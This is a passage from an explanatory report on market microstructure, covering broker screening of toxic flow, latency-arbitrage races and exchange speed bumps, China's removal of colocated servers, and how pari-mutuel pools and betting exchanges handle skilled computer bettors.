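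Cartea and colleagues trained their network on about a month of LMAX's euro–dollar trades, then tested it on trades from August to October 2022. They compared it with two standard statistical methods and a running average of past toxicity, which they included because many firms judge clients rather than individual trades. The average was no better than chance at identifying toxic trades. The network was the most accurate method at every time limit, and its choices also earned the most on the trades kept and avoided the most losses on the trades passed on.

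The size of the gain is less clear. A typical toxic trade cost the broker about $70 per million euros and a typical benign one earned about $80, or a loss of 14 cents and a gain of 16 cents on the median trade of €2,000. Cartea and colleagues gave each method whichever of ten cutoffs earned the most in the test period, while a real broker would have to choose its cutoff in advance. They also assumed that the broker's own trades on the exchange would not move the price, and left to later work how much the profits would vary by chance. A follow-up, *A Simple Strategy to Deal with Toxic Flow* (2025), derives a formula for how much of the flow from informed and uninformed clients to keep, and gives an algorithm that learns the strategy directly from data.

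The model's time limits ranged from 1 to 70 seconds, so, like a short markout, it is unlikely to detect a client whose forecasts take weeks to come true. It would keep some of that client's trades and pass others on for reasons that had little to do with the forecasts.

### How much screening replaces a second of speed

Dealers can reduce their losses to faster traders by rejecting informed orders or updating their prices more often. Adadurov and colleagues worked out how much of one defence it takes to replace the other.

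In their model, a maker sets its prices around the current price on a larger exchange and cannot change them for a fixed time. Informed traders see the new outside price just before the time is up, and trade if it has moved by more than the half-spread. A share θ of potential orders is informed, and the maker manages to reject a fraction η of those. Its break-even half-spread *s* solves

(1 − θ)*s* = θ(1 − η)*A*(*s*).

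The left side is the market maker's income from uninformed traders. *A*(*s*) is the average amount by which the price movement exceeds the half-spread, counting movements smaller than the half-spread as zero. *A* increases the longer the maker's prices stay fixed.

Compare a maker that updates its prices every 12 seconds with one that updates every second and rejects nobody. For both to charge the same half-spread *s*₀, the slower one has to reject enough informed orders to bring its losses down to the faster one's:

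required screening = 1 − *A*₁(*s*₀) ÷ *A*₁₂(*s*₀).

When informed orders are rare, the half-spread is close to zero, and the formula simplifies to one minus the ratio of the average price movement over 1 second to the average over 12 seconds. If prices followed a Gaussian random walk, the average movement over 12 seconds would be √12, or about 3.5, times the average over 1 second, so the slower maker would have to reject 71.1% of informed orders.

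The slower maker needs more screening with real prices. Adadurov and colleagues used the price of the cryptocurrency ether on Binance, a large exchange, from June to August 2026. The price moved by an average of 0.292 basis points over one second and 1.880 over 12 seconds, or 6.4 times as much, so the required screening is 84.5%. The price did not change in 73% of seconds and moved sharply in a few of the others, so a maker that updates every second usually faces no movement. This pattern accounts for about 10 of the 13 extra percentage points, and the rest arises because movements tend to continue from one second to the next. The required screening stays between 84.5% and 85.2% until informed orders make up about a quarter of the total, and is at most 90.9% when they make up 90%.

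These figures assume that the maker never rejects an uninformed order by mistake. If it does, the screen's quality depends on the ratio between the shares of informed and uninformed orders it accepts. A screen that accepts 10% of informed orders and 80% of uninformed ones is as good as one that rejects 87.5% of informed orders and no uninformed ones, since 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.80 is 0.875. If it accepts only 60% of uninformed orders, the equivalent figure falls to 83%, which is too low to match the faster maker.

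When two makers are equally fast, even modest screening helps. If about 70% of potential orders are informed, a maker that updates every second and rejects nobody needs a half-spread of 0.454 basis points. Rejecting a quarter of informed orders lowers this by 0.084 basis points, and rejecting three-quarters lowers it by 0.302. The half-spread falls by a smaller proportion than the share of informed orders rejected because a narrower spread lets informed traders profit from smaller price movements.

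Some venues cannot screen orders at all. An *automated market maker* is a program on a blockchain that holds a pool of two currencies and uses a formula to set the exchange rate from the amounts it holds. It has to fill any order that meets the formula, whoever sent it, and its price changes only when somebody trades. On the Ethereum blockchain, trades go through in batches about 12 seconds apart, so prices can become outdated between batches. The only defences against trades at outdated prices are higher fees and a shorter interval between batches.

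Adadurov and colleagues measured the effect in 1.7 million trades in four such pools, which exchange ether for a digital dollar. When ether's price had moved by more than 10 basis points in the past minute, customers who traded in the direction of the movement got prices that were on average about 0.9 basis points better than Binance's midpoint, while those who traded against it got prices about 3.5 basis points worse. After adjustment for differences between the pools, the gap was about 5.5 basis points, and customers who traded with the movement got the better prices in all four pools. Binance's price did not move further in their favour over the next five seconds. A markout calculated from Binance's prices would therefore not have shown the pools' loss, which happened at the moment of the trade.

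The model holds the mix of customers fixed, but faster updates could attract more informed traders. In an earlier simulation, Adadurov and others found that one-second trading on Ethereum would increase the number of trades exploiting price differences with central exchanges by 535%.

The informed traders in this model know only the current price on another exchange, so a maker can defend itself by copying that price more often. This does not work against an AI agent whose estimate is better than the outside price, because there is no updated price to copy. The maker would have to recognise the agent's orders and reject them, or make an equally good forecast itself. Adadurov and colleagues show that a maker need not widen its spread for a price movement it can predict, because it can shift both its buying and selling prices in advance.

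### Where the refused orders go

When a dealer turns away a better predictor, that trader has to go elsewhere, often at a worse price. GFXC suggests that clients whose requests regularly fail the price check consider whether their own trades are moving the market. It also notes that some currency venues offer firm prices without last look. But anyone can trade at those prices, including other traders whom dealers have refused, so market makers there need wider spreads.

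Informed and uninformed traders can end up in different venues even when nobody rejects an order. A *dark pool* is a private venue that does not display its orders, and many match buyers with sellers at the midpoint of the exchange's bid and ask prices. In a model by Zhu (2014), cited by Adadurov and colleagues, informed traders crowd onto one side of the pool because they all want to buy or all want to sell at the same time. Many find nobody to trade with and move to the exchange. Uninformed traders are split more evenly between buying and selling, so they are more likely to trade in the pool. An AI agent that reached the same conclusion as many other agents would also have trouble finding someone to trade with there.

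An agent might avoid this for a while by trading through an ordinary investor's account. Wholesalers that sort orders by whether the customer is a professional would treat the agent's orders as uninformed and fill them at good prices. But wholesalers can already give different brokers different prices for the same trade. If enough of one broker's customers used agents that forecast well, that broker's orders would become less profitable to fill, and the wholesaler could offer worse prices to all of the broker's customers.

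Dealers can reduce a better predictor's profit without identifying it if they can recognise enough of the uninformed traders. In the earlier example, where uninformed customers leave as the spread widens, a market maker facing ten better predictors for every hundred uninformed traders could break even with a half-spread of 4.6 cents. If wholesalers took half of the uninformed traders, the market maker would face twenty better predictors for every hundred remaining uninformed traders, and it could not break even at any half-spread.

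## How exchanges slow down faster traders

A currency dealer can reject an order from a client who seems too well informed, but a stock exchange normally has to match every valid order it receives. Some exchanges instead delay orders briefly so that market makers have time to withdraw outdated offers before faster traders accept them. This delay, called a *speed bump*, is aimed at latency arbitrage, the practice of using a speed advantage to profit from outdated prices.

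### A race for an outdated offer

Suppose a market maker in London offers 1,000 shares at £10.00 when stock-index futures jump in Chicago. Every firm with a fast connection can see that the shares are now worth about £10.05. The market maker tries to cancel its offer, and at almost the same moment four other firms send orders to buy at £10.00. The exchange's *matching engine*, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers, handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, all four buy orders fail. If a buy order arrives first, the firm that sent it gains about £50 at the market maker's expense, the other three get nothing, and the market maker receives a message that it was too late to cancel.

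Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in 2015 that a market maker loses money even on news that everyone sees at once, because the exchange processes messages one by one and somebody's message always comes first. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) summarises this result before measuring the cost of the race to be first.

Faster equipment does not reduce what races over outdated offers cost ordinary customers. Suppose five equally fast firms compete. One, the market maker, posts offers, and the other four try to trade on each offer when it becomes outdated, which is worth £50 to whoever succeeds. However fast they all are, the market maker cancels in time in one race out of five, so it loses an average of £40 per race, while each of the others gains £10. Any of the five could swap roles, so the market maker must also end up £10 ahead, or it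 would stop posting offers. It therefore needs £50 from its ordinary customers for every race. With ten firms, the market maker would lose £45 and the others would gain £5 each, but ordinary customers would still pay £50.

Each firm has a reason to buy faster equipment, but if all five buy it, each still wins one race in five. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every firm must pay for speed to avoid losing, but all would be better off if none did. A slow market maker loses every race, and £50 each time, but breaks even at the same prices as the fast one. Slow firms can therefore keep posting offers, and they supply much of what the fast firms take.

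### What the races cost

Researchers struggled to measure these races because ordinary market data record only what changed the list of offers, which leaves out attempts to buy that arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues instead used records that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority obtained from the London Stock Exchange under its legal powers. These contained every message to and from the exchange, including failed attempts, for 350 large British companies over 43 trading days in 2015, or about 2.2 billion messages.

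Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that nobody could have been reacting to the first one, which means they were most likely responses to the same news. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second) to process a message and report the result, and the fastest trader needed another 29 to respond. For a share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, they found an average of 537 races a day. Chance alone would put two such messages within 200 microseconds of each other about 1.4 times a day.

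The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange after the first losing one, because the exchange's computers passed messages on at slightly varying speeds. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the money traded.

Six firms won 82% of the races. Four of them mostly accepted other people's offers, while the other two also posted many offers of their own.

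| Participants | Share of races won | Share of race trading as taker | Share of race trading as maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four firms that mostly take | 54% | 57% | 11% |
| Two firms that take and post | 28% | 22% | 31% |
| Everyone else | about 20% | about 20% | 58% |

Purchases or sales won about 90% of races, and cancellations won 10%. Cancellations should win more often if every market maker were as fast as its rivals, so the figures are consistent with slower firms posting many of the offers.

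A race was worth just under £2 on average, about half of the smallest price change allowed, and a fifth of races lost money for the winner within a second. But there were about 71,000 races a day across the 350 companies. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. An investor who buys £100,000 of shares therefore pays about £5.30 to cover the market makers' losses in races. The *effective spread*, which measures what takers pay compared with the midpoint price, averaged just over 3 basis points, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market without races would reduce it by 17%.

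The paper also reports that price movements caused by race trades amount to a third of the effective spread. This is higher than the 17% figure because it includes the whole movement, while the 17% includes only what the winner of a race keeps after paying the half-spread. The 17% is the better guide to what investors would save.

Their worldwide estimate, about $5 billion a year in shares alone, is much less certain. It comes from applying the relationship between trading volume, volatility and race profits in London in 2015 to every other stock market. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. These amounts don't support the claim that latency arbitrage is a myth or that it should worry ordinary savers, but large investors would notice a 17% cut in the cost of trading.

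There is little direct evidence from other exchanges. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) studied futures trading on CME, the large Chicago exchange, where orders often reach the matching engine within microseconds of each other. The leading explanation is races like those in London, but the study could not confirm this because CME's public data omit failed messages.

### How exchanges can change the race

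The simplest speed bump delays every message by the same amount. This doesn't change whether the market maker's cancellation arrives before the rival's purchase, so the delay helps only if something else is exempt from it.

In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rosenbaum (2026) describes how IEX, an American exchange, delays orders. Every incoming order passes through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which adds 350 microseconds. IEX's own feed of prices from other exchanges does not go through the coil. When IEX's software predicts from that feed that a price is about to change, it reprices the affected offers before orders in the coil can reach them.

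The coil delays orders long enough for IEX to react to price changes at other exchanges. Information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. If a price changes at another exchange and a trader with the fastest link immediately sends an order to IEX, the order reaches the coil after 185 microseconds and the matching engine after 535. Even if IEX learned of the change by the slowest route, after 341 microseconds, it would have 194 microseconds to act before the order reached the matching engine. The customer chooses an order type that allows this repricing and does not need fast equipment.

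An exchange can instead delay takers and let makers cancel without delay. A market maker that needs 800 microseconds to react to news would lose every race to firms that react in 10, but it would win them all if the exchange held takers' orders for one millisecond (1,000 microseconds). The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds for takers in 2015, and the German derivatives exchange Eurex began delaying takers of some share options in 2019. As with last look, the market maker gets time to reconsider after a taker has committed, but it has to cancel without seeing the taker's order and cannot reject one customer and accept another.

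Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fill them at a single price that balances buying and selling. All orders that arrive within the interval count as simultaneous.

Holding auctions at fixed intervals reduces the advantage of speed in two ways. First, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than the market maker benefits only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, when the firm can react in time and the market maker cannot. With an interval of a tenth of a second, that is one piece of news in 10,000. Second, even if the market maker fails to cancel its £10.00 offer, four firms that all know the shares are worth £10.05 must outbid each other. The auction price rises to about £10.05, and the market maker sells for roughly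 what the shares are worth. In a continuous market, the firms compete by being first, so the price stays at £10.00.

Batch auctions make everyone wait half the interval on average, a delay most investors would never notice. The harder problem is that other exchanges would keep trading continuously. Prices there would change many times during each interval, and traders who wanted to act immediately could go there instead.

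### What happened when exchanges tried delays

The evidence from real exchanges conflicts. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues, 2017) found that the delay on TSX Alpha raised costs for large investors. Suppose a pension fund wants 10,000 shares and four exchanges, including Alpha, each offer 2,500 at $20.00. The fund sends each exchange an order at the same time. Three trade immediately, but Alpha delays the fourth. Market makers see the three purchases, realise that a large buyer is active, and raise their Alpha offers to $20.01 before the fourth order gets through. The fund pays $25 more, even if it has no special information about the shares. An investor who wants only 500 shares avoids this because one exchange can fill the whole order, so no earlier purchases reveal it.

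The fund could send its Alpha order first and wait, but the random length of the delay makes it hard to time the other three. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews, Devani and colleagues, 2018), a Bank of Canada study of the same change, found no evidence that it affected trading costs across the Canadian market as a whole. Both findings can be true if small investors gained roughly what large ones lost, leaving the market-wide average about the same.

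Liquidity in French share options improved on Eurex after it introduced its delay, which also applies only to takers. This is probably because options market makers mainly worry about changes in the price of the underlying share, which trades elsewhere and whose price changes before the option's does. The delay lets them update their quotes without having the fastest link to the stock market. But Eurex competes with the Paris exchange for these options, so some of the improvement may have come from market makers moving their quotes from Paris to Eurex.

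Betfair, the British betting exchange, delays bets during live events by several seconds, and bettors can cancel their existing offers during the delay. The delay has to last seconds to protect television viewers' offers, because someone in the stadium sees a goal seconds before they do. Brown and Yang, in *Slowing Down Fast Traders* (2016), found that liquidity improved when the delay was longer. Betfair also avoids Alpha's problem because it dominates this kind of betting, so large bettors rarely need to split a bet across several exchanges.

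Two American exchanges, IEX and NYSE American, have used the same 350-microsecond delay for all traders. IEX became a full exchange in 2016, and other exchanges then had to send customers to it whenever it had the best price. Edwin Hu, an economist at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, found that this did not harm market quality and may have improved it. NYSE American, a small exchange owned by the New York Stock Exchange, copied the delay in 2017 but dropped it in 2019. IEX has kept the delay and gained about 3% of American share trading. Comparing two exchanges can't isolate the cause of their different results, but it does show that a delay alone is not enough to attract customers.

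In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency investment?*, Khapko and Zoican (2021) had people trade in a simulated market in a laboratory and decide how much to pay for faster access. Participants paid less when the exchange delayed only takers. This supports the claim that delays can reduce competition over speed, but participants had only one market, so the experiment could not show whether fast traders would move to another exchange.

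| Exchange | Whose orders it delays | How makers escape | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSX Alpha, from 2015 | Takers, 1–3 milliseconds | They cancel during the delay | Higher costs for large investors, no clear effect on the whole market |
| Eurex share options, from 2019 | Takers, a few milliseconds | They cancel during the delay | Better liquidity in French options |
| Betfair, live events | New bets, several seconds | They cancel during the delay | Better liquidity with a longer delay |
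| IEX, from 2016 | Everyone, 350 microseconds | The exchange reprices their offers | No harm to market quality |
| NYSE American, 2017–2019 | Everyone, 350 microseconds | The exchange reprices some hidden orders | Exchange dropped the delay |

Delays seem to work best when makers use the extra time to react to outside news, such as a goal or a change in a share price, and worst when makers can use it to react to the customer's own trades on other exchanges.

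If one exchange becomes harder for fast firms to exploit, they will concentrate on the others, and market makers there will need wider spreads. TSX Alpha also paid takers a small rebate at the time, which attracted small investors' orders and so drew less informed orders away from the other exchanges, as wholesalers do. The estimated 17% saving in London assumes that races disappear from the whole market, so a single exchange cannot expect to achieve it by adopting a speed bump.

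### The fight over the rules in the United States

Under American rules, the design of one exchange affects brokers and other exchanges too, because they generally have to send an order to whichever exchange displays the best price. They can't ignore an exchange even if its offers might disappear before an order arrives.

In 2019 Cboe, a large exchange company, asked the SEC to let it delay takers by four milliseconds on EDGA, one of its smaller stock exchanges. The SEC rejected the plan in February 2020, saying Cboe had not shown that the delay would not discriminate unfairly between customers. Six months later the SEC let IEX extend its repricing from hidden offers to publicly displayed ones. IEX's repricing applied only when its formula predicted a price change, whereas Cboe's delay would have applied to takers all day.

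Citadel Securities, a market maker and one of the largest high-speed traders, sued over the IEX decision and lost in 2022. According to IEX's figures, about 24% of the trading on its exchange took place in the 0.007% of the day, less than two seconds, when its formula was predicting a price change. A pension fund is very unlikely to trade at such moments by chance, so the court accepted the SEC's conclusion that fast traders were aiming for them.

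IEX then proposed an exchange for options. Its lawyers argued that market makers there are more exposed to faster traders, and the SEC agreed. American exchanges list about 11,000 stocks but 1.5 million options, because each stock has many options with different prices and expiry dates. When one stock's price changes, a market maker may need to update thousands of quotes, and a faster firm could trade against any of them before the update. Market makers also post more than 99% of the quotes in options, so ordinary investors have few others to trade with. On IEX's new exchange, market makers can have their quotes cancelled or repriced automatically when a formula that watches eleven other exchanges detects signs of a price change. The SEC approved the plan in September 2025, and Citadel sued again.

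Citadel's most substantial objection was that the protection works in only one direction, like currency dealers' asymmetric last look. IEX withdraws or raises an offer when its formula predicts that the option will gain value, but leaves the offer in place when the formula predicts a fall. Rosenbaum answered that IEX only speeds up changes the market maker would make anyway, and that it follows a published formula and ignores whether anyone is trying to trade. Rosenbaum also argued that investors will benefit if market makers respond by offering better prices.

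The harm from this one-sidedness depends on how often the protection applies. IEX calculated that it would affect quotes for much less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, which is under a quarter of a second. Citadel pointed out that for certain options the figure reached 0.2%, or about 47 seconds, and suggested that ordinary customers might trade most heavily at exactly those times. The court found no evidence for this suggestion. Citadel also complained that the SEC had not examined its own database of orders, which might have settled the question. Rosenbaum replied that the database receives more than 400 billion records a day, and that the law gave the SEC at most 90 days to decide.

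The Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals ruled against Citadel on all points on 29 May 2026. The ruling shows that the SEC acted lawfully but not that the design will work, because the court had to accept the SEC's factual findings if a reasonable person could have reached them. The evidence that latency arbitrage is a problem in options consisted largely of letters from five market makers, who stand to benefit from the new exchange. One said that it spends at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to faster traders, and another said that the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. IEX also showed that spreads in options had nearly doubled over a decade, but many things besides latency arbitrage could have caused that. The court's figure of more than $5 billion in annual losses comes from British estimates for shares and does not directly measure losses in American options.

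Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026) reported that the decision cleared the way for the exchange to open later that year. In October, OCC (2026), the clearing house that stands between buyers and sellers of American options, announced that it would handle IEX's trades. Once trading begins, it will produce the data that the court case lacked.

Other regulators have also had to rule on such proposals, including plans for delays at ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange in 2019. Aquilina and colleagues noted in 2021 that regulators had reached no broad consensus.

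### China moves the servers

Chinese regulators took away fast traders' server locations instead of adding a device to the exchange. In many countries, trading firms pay to put their servers in the same building as the exchange's matching engine, a practice called *colocation*. In China, they did this through brokers, who offered the space to attract clients.

In January 2026, Bloomberg's *China clamping down on high-speed traders, removing data servers* reported that futures exchanges in Shanghai and Guangzhou had told brokers to move their clients' servers out of the exchanges' computer rooms. People familiar with the matter said regulators had led the move. The Shanghai Futures Exchange set a deadline of the end of February for high-speed clients and 30 April for others. The affected firms included Citadel Securities, Jane Street and Jump Trading. Futures exchanges also made preliminary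 plans to add two milliseconds to connections from servers housed elsewhere, nearly six times IEX's delay.

第一财经's *上交所行动之后深交所也将切换交易线路，周边机房已“供应紧张”* (2026) reported that the Shanghai Stock Exchange finished closing its fast internal connections on 31 July, and that brokers expected to clear their equipment from its data centre by the end of September and from the Shenzhen exchange's by early October. A Shenzhen document set a minimum round-trip time of two milliseconds for messages. In June, Wu Qing, the chairman of China's securities regulator, had promised to prevent the "abuse of technological advantages", according to Xinhua's *China's securities regulator pledges to refine program trading, boost top-tier institutions* (2026).

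Trading firms immediately began competing for space in the nearest buildings. *Server Rack Rents Near Shanghai Stock Exchange Surge as Quants Scramble* (Zhou, Fang and Liang, 2026) found that the monthly rent for a standard rack near the exchange's data centre had risen from 7,000 yuan to around 10,000. 证券时报's *毫秒之争 “近交易所”机房租金上涨* put the increase at 40% to 50%. Futures brokers also moved clients' servers to nearby data centres and expected little disruption, according to *Brokers must shift HFT servers after China colocation ban*.

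Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip to a server 200 kilometres away takes about two milliseconds. If the exchanges slowed every shorter connection to exactly two milliseconds, a server next door would have no advantage over one 100 kilometres away, and nobody would pay extra for it. Traders who pay the higher rents near the exchange presumably expect the exchanges to add the delay on top of the travel time, or to enforce the minimum unevenly. In that case, traders still compete on speed, and the landlords near the exchange collect some of the money that brokers used to.

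### Why exchanges that sell speed resist reform

Exchanges earn money from the race for speed by renting out space near their matching engines and selling faster connections and data feeds. These services would lose much of their value if a microsecond stopped mattering. The Swiss exchange operator SIX promotes what it calls Europe's largest microwave network, which links Zurich with London, Frankfurt and Milan. Microwave links are faster than fibre-optic cable because they follow a straighter line and their signals travel faster through air than light does through glass. SIX also plans to offer access to other exchanges and their customers.

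The races also bring in trading fees. If a fifth of an exchange's volume takes place in races, ending them could cost it up to a fifth of its trading fees, while most of the savings would go to investors who may trade elsewhere. If the reform did attract customers, rivals could copy it, and the first exchange would then lose its income from speed without keeping its advantage.

Aquilina and colleagues argue that the fast firms and others who profit from the race have a strong reason to preserve the current system. The litigation over IEX is consistent with this, as three competing options exchanges filed a brief supporting Citadel. Exchanges can also have an honest reason to object, if the rules force their customers to chase quotes that vanish. But the profit motive helps explain why delays have mostly come from small stock exchanges, such as IEX, TSX Alpha and NYSE American, which had little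 income from speed to lose and needed a way to stand out. In China, regulators forced the change on exchanges that dominate their markets.

### Advantages that outlast the delay

A delay protects a market maker only if the news reaches it before the delay ends. If an AI agent works out from public filings that a company will miss its sales forecast, and nobody else reaches the same conclusion for an hour, IEX's 350-microsecond delay doesn't help the maker. Prices on other exchanges don't change while the agent's order travels through the coil, so IEX's formula doesn't reprice anything and the maker has no reason to cancel. Delays of two milliseconds in Shanghai or several seconds on Betfair would make no difference either.

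Fund managers in China made the same distinction between fast trading and forecasting. 杨 (2026), in *交易所接入规范落地，券商服务器柜台迎调整，量化机构寻求机房解决方案*, quotes one as saying that the new rules would hurt high-frequency strategies but have little effect on medium- and low-frequency ones. Another said that large funds compete mainly through research and modelling, and that only a minority of strategies depend on speed.

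If an exchange lengthened the delay to match the agent's advantage, say to an hour, market makers could cancel for an hour after a customer had agreed to buy, and their offers would be of little use to anybody who needed to trade. Batch auctions have a similar limit. An agent that alone knows the shares are worth more can bid slightly above the market maker's offer in the next auction and buy at close to the old price, because nobody bids against it.

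Auctions would help if many agents reached the same conclusion at the same time. If fifty copies of one AI model read a company's announcement and all decided to buy within the same tenth of a second, a continuous exchange would give the whole profit to whichever order arrived first. In an auction, the copies would bid against each other, and much of the profit would go to the market maker and other sellers. As more traders use the same models, an advantage in reasoning could more often turn into a race to place the first order.

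Faster traders can also exploit an AI agent. A good forecaster may prefer to post offers and wait, as the successful traders on Polymarket mostly do, but an agent that takes seconds to reason about news cannot cancel its offers in microseconds. On an exchange without a speed bump, faster firms would trade against its outdated offers whenever a price changed elsewhere, as they did with slower participants in London. A speed bump could protect the agent from these firms even if it cannot protect other people from the agent's forecasts.

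## Pools, betting exchanges and prediction markets

Racing pools, betting exchanges such as Betfair, and prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket take a commission on bets their customers make with one another, so they do not lose money directly to a better predictor, as a bookmaker would. At first they benefit from a skilled customer, whose bets earn them commission and give other customers someone to bet against. They lose commission later, when the skilled customer withdraws winnings that other customers would have kept betting.

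### How winners drain an exchange

Suppose an exchange charges a 5% commission on winnings, and a customer deposits £100 and loses it to another customer, who pays £5 and keeps £95. If the winner is an ordinary customer who keeps betting, someone else eventually wins the £95 and pays £4.75, and so on until the exchange has collected nearly all of the £100. If the winner is a professional who withdraws the money, the exchange collects only £5.

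Let *c* be the ordinary commission rate and *k* the rate for skilled customers. Each time money changes hands, there is a chance *s* that it goes to a skilled customer, who withdraws it. The share of deposits that the exchange eventually collects is then

(*ks* + *c*(1 − *s*)) ÷ (*c* + *s* − *cs*).

| Chance that a skilled customer wins the money | Everyone pays 5% | Skilled customers pay 20% | Skilled customers pay 60% |
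|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 51% | 59% | 79% |
| 20% | 21% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 62% |

At a flat 5% commission, even a 5% chance of losing to a professional costs the exchange about half its income. The exchange would be better off with the professionals only if they nearly doubled deposits, for example by offering other customers better odds. The table also assumes skilled customers will stay whatever they are charged, which is doubtful at 60%.

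Betfair's *Annual Report and Accounts 2012* (2012) similarly describes the company's aim of turning many of its customers into "better bettors", which would increase revenue by improving the recycling of money between customers. But in its ordinary bookmaking business, where Betfair bore the losses itself, it limited the stakes of certain customers.

### How a late bet changes a pool

In a *pari-mutuel* pool, the usual form of betting at American racetracks, the track collects all the stakes, deducts a fixed percentage called the *takeout*, and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. Nobody knows the final payout until betting closes, and the odds on the screen show what the payout would be if betting stopped at that moment.

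Suppose three horses have attracted $100,000 and the takeout is 20%, which leaves $80,000 for the winners. Horse A has $20,000 of the stakes, so it would pay $4.00 per dollar. A computer team knows that A has a 30% chance of winning, so a dollar on A would return an average of $1.20. But the team's own bet lowers the payout. If the pool holds *T* dollars, of which *S* are on A, the takeout is *t* and the horse's chance is *p*, the team's average profit from betting *x* dollars is

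*x* × [*p*(1 − *t*)(*T* + *x*) ÷ (*S* + *x*) − 1].

The team earns the most, an average of $233, when it bets about $2,480. If it bet more than about $5,260, it would lose money on average.

| Horse | Stakes before the team bets | Payout per $1 before | Payout per $1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20,000 | $4.00 | $3.65 |
| B | $50,000 | $1.60 | $1.64 |
| C | $30,000 | $2.67 | $2.73 |

The track earns an extra $496 from the takeout on the team's bet, and the other bettors are $729 worse off on average. Most of them will not notice, but somebody who backed A at $4.00 sees the payout fall to $3.65. This is a form of adverse selection, because the payout on a horse falls when a better predictor also backs it and rises a little when the better predictor backs another.

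The team gains by waiting until the last few seconds, when it can see nearly all the other stakes and nobody has time to respond to its own. Its most profitable stake and the resulting profit both grow in proportion to the pool. A pool therefore limits a better predictor's profit without identifying the predictor, but it cannot stop the predictor from taking money from everyone else.

### Bill Benter and betting rebates

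Hong Kong has some of the world's largest racing pools, and its horses race repeatedly against one another, which makes their results easier to model. Bill Benter, an American who had previously counted cards at blackjack, began betting there with a computer model in the 1980s. Benter (1994), in *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems*, explained that a model of the horses was not enough by itself. The public's odds contained information that the model lacked, so he combined the two. If the model gives horse *i* a chance *f*ᵢ and the public's odds imply π*ᵢ*, the combined estimate is proportional to

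*f*ᵢ^α × π*ᵢ*^β,

with the weights α and β chosen to fit past races. The combined estimate was more accurate than either the model or the public.

In the example above, the public has put 20% of its money on A. Suppose the 30% is only a model's estimate, and past races justify giving it and the public's 20% weights of one half each. Treating B and C as a single rival gives a combined estimate of about 24.7%. A dollar bet on A at $4.00 would then return slightly less than a dollar on average, so the team would not bet.

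A rebate can change this. American tracks and the betting services that send them bets often return part of the takeout to their largest customers, including computer teams, while ordinary bettors pay it in full. If the team receives 10% of its stakes back, its best bet on A is about $1,220. It loses an average of $70 in the pool but receives $122 in rebates, so it comes out $52 ahead. After paying the rebate, the track keeps $122 on a bet it would not otherwise have received. The other bettors lose an additional $174, which covers the team's profit and the track's share.

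Hong Kong's operator, the Jockey Club, first accepted this kind of betting and later restricted it. Kit Chellel's 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek profile of Benter reported that his operation had won close to $1 billion and that the club eventually cut off computer teams' betting accounts. The teams could still bet in cash at the club's shops, which was much slower.

### New York's limits on late computer betting

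The New York Racing Association (NYRA), which runs the state's three main thoroughbred tracks, has published unusually detailed results of restricting computer-assisted wagering (CAW) teams. In 2021 it barred them from the win pool in the last two minutes before a race. *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (McKenna, 2026) describes a further rule that bars CAW from the other pools in the last minute. NYRA counts betting as computer-assisted if it exceeds six bets per second, and reserves two of its multi-race pools for ordinary customers.

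The rule took effect on 5 February 2026, but NYRA suspended it the next day while upgrading its betting system (Hegarty 2026, *NYRA temporarily suspends CAW restrictions*). On the first day, one computer team put $206,700 on three win bets in the opening race, and all three lost. The restrictions returned on 11 February.

NYRA's measures on computer-assisted wagering (CAW) made the odds steadier. Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026) reports that NYRA's index of late odds changes fell from 5.95 in January to 2.59. NYRA developed the index with a racing security agency. Most of the remaining teams placed their bets just before the cutoff, and some continued afterwards at six bets per second. The rule gives other customers more time to see the teams' bets but does not make the teams' forecasts less accurate.

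NYRA lost revenue at first. Horse Racing Nation's *CAW handle drops nearly 50% at NYRA amid new rules* (2026) reported that computer betting had fallen by 48.4% by late May, and that its share of all betting had dropped from 20–22% to 12–13%. Two of about 20 teams caused the decline. Other customers bet 2.6% less, while the overall market fell by 3.4%, so the new rules had not yet led them to bet more. These figures imply that total betting fell by about 12%. David O'Rourke, NYRA's chief executive, called the loss "an investment in the player".

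The summer results were better. At Saratoga, NYRA's most popular track, computer betting fell by $41.3 million (24.2%) from 2025, but other customers bet 10.2% more, according to Daily Racing Form's *Saratoga 2026* (2026). Their betting rose by about $72 million, and total betting reached a record $905 million. The weather probably accounted for some of the increase, because rain moved only 17 races from grass to dirt, compared with 33 a year earlier, and grass races there attract more runners. The result is consistent with ordinary customers returning once late swings in the odds became rarer, but a single summer is not enough evidence to confirm that explanation.

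Seven bettors have sued racetracks and the companies that run computer betting systems under a federal racketeering law, arguing that computer betting has turned American pools into an illegal gambling operation. The defendants asked the court in September to dismiss the case, according to *Churchill Downs, NYRA and Stronach Move to Dismiss the Horseplayers' "Rigged Pools" RICO Suit* (Tupikova, 2026).

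### Betfair's charges on winners

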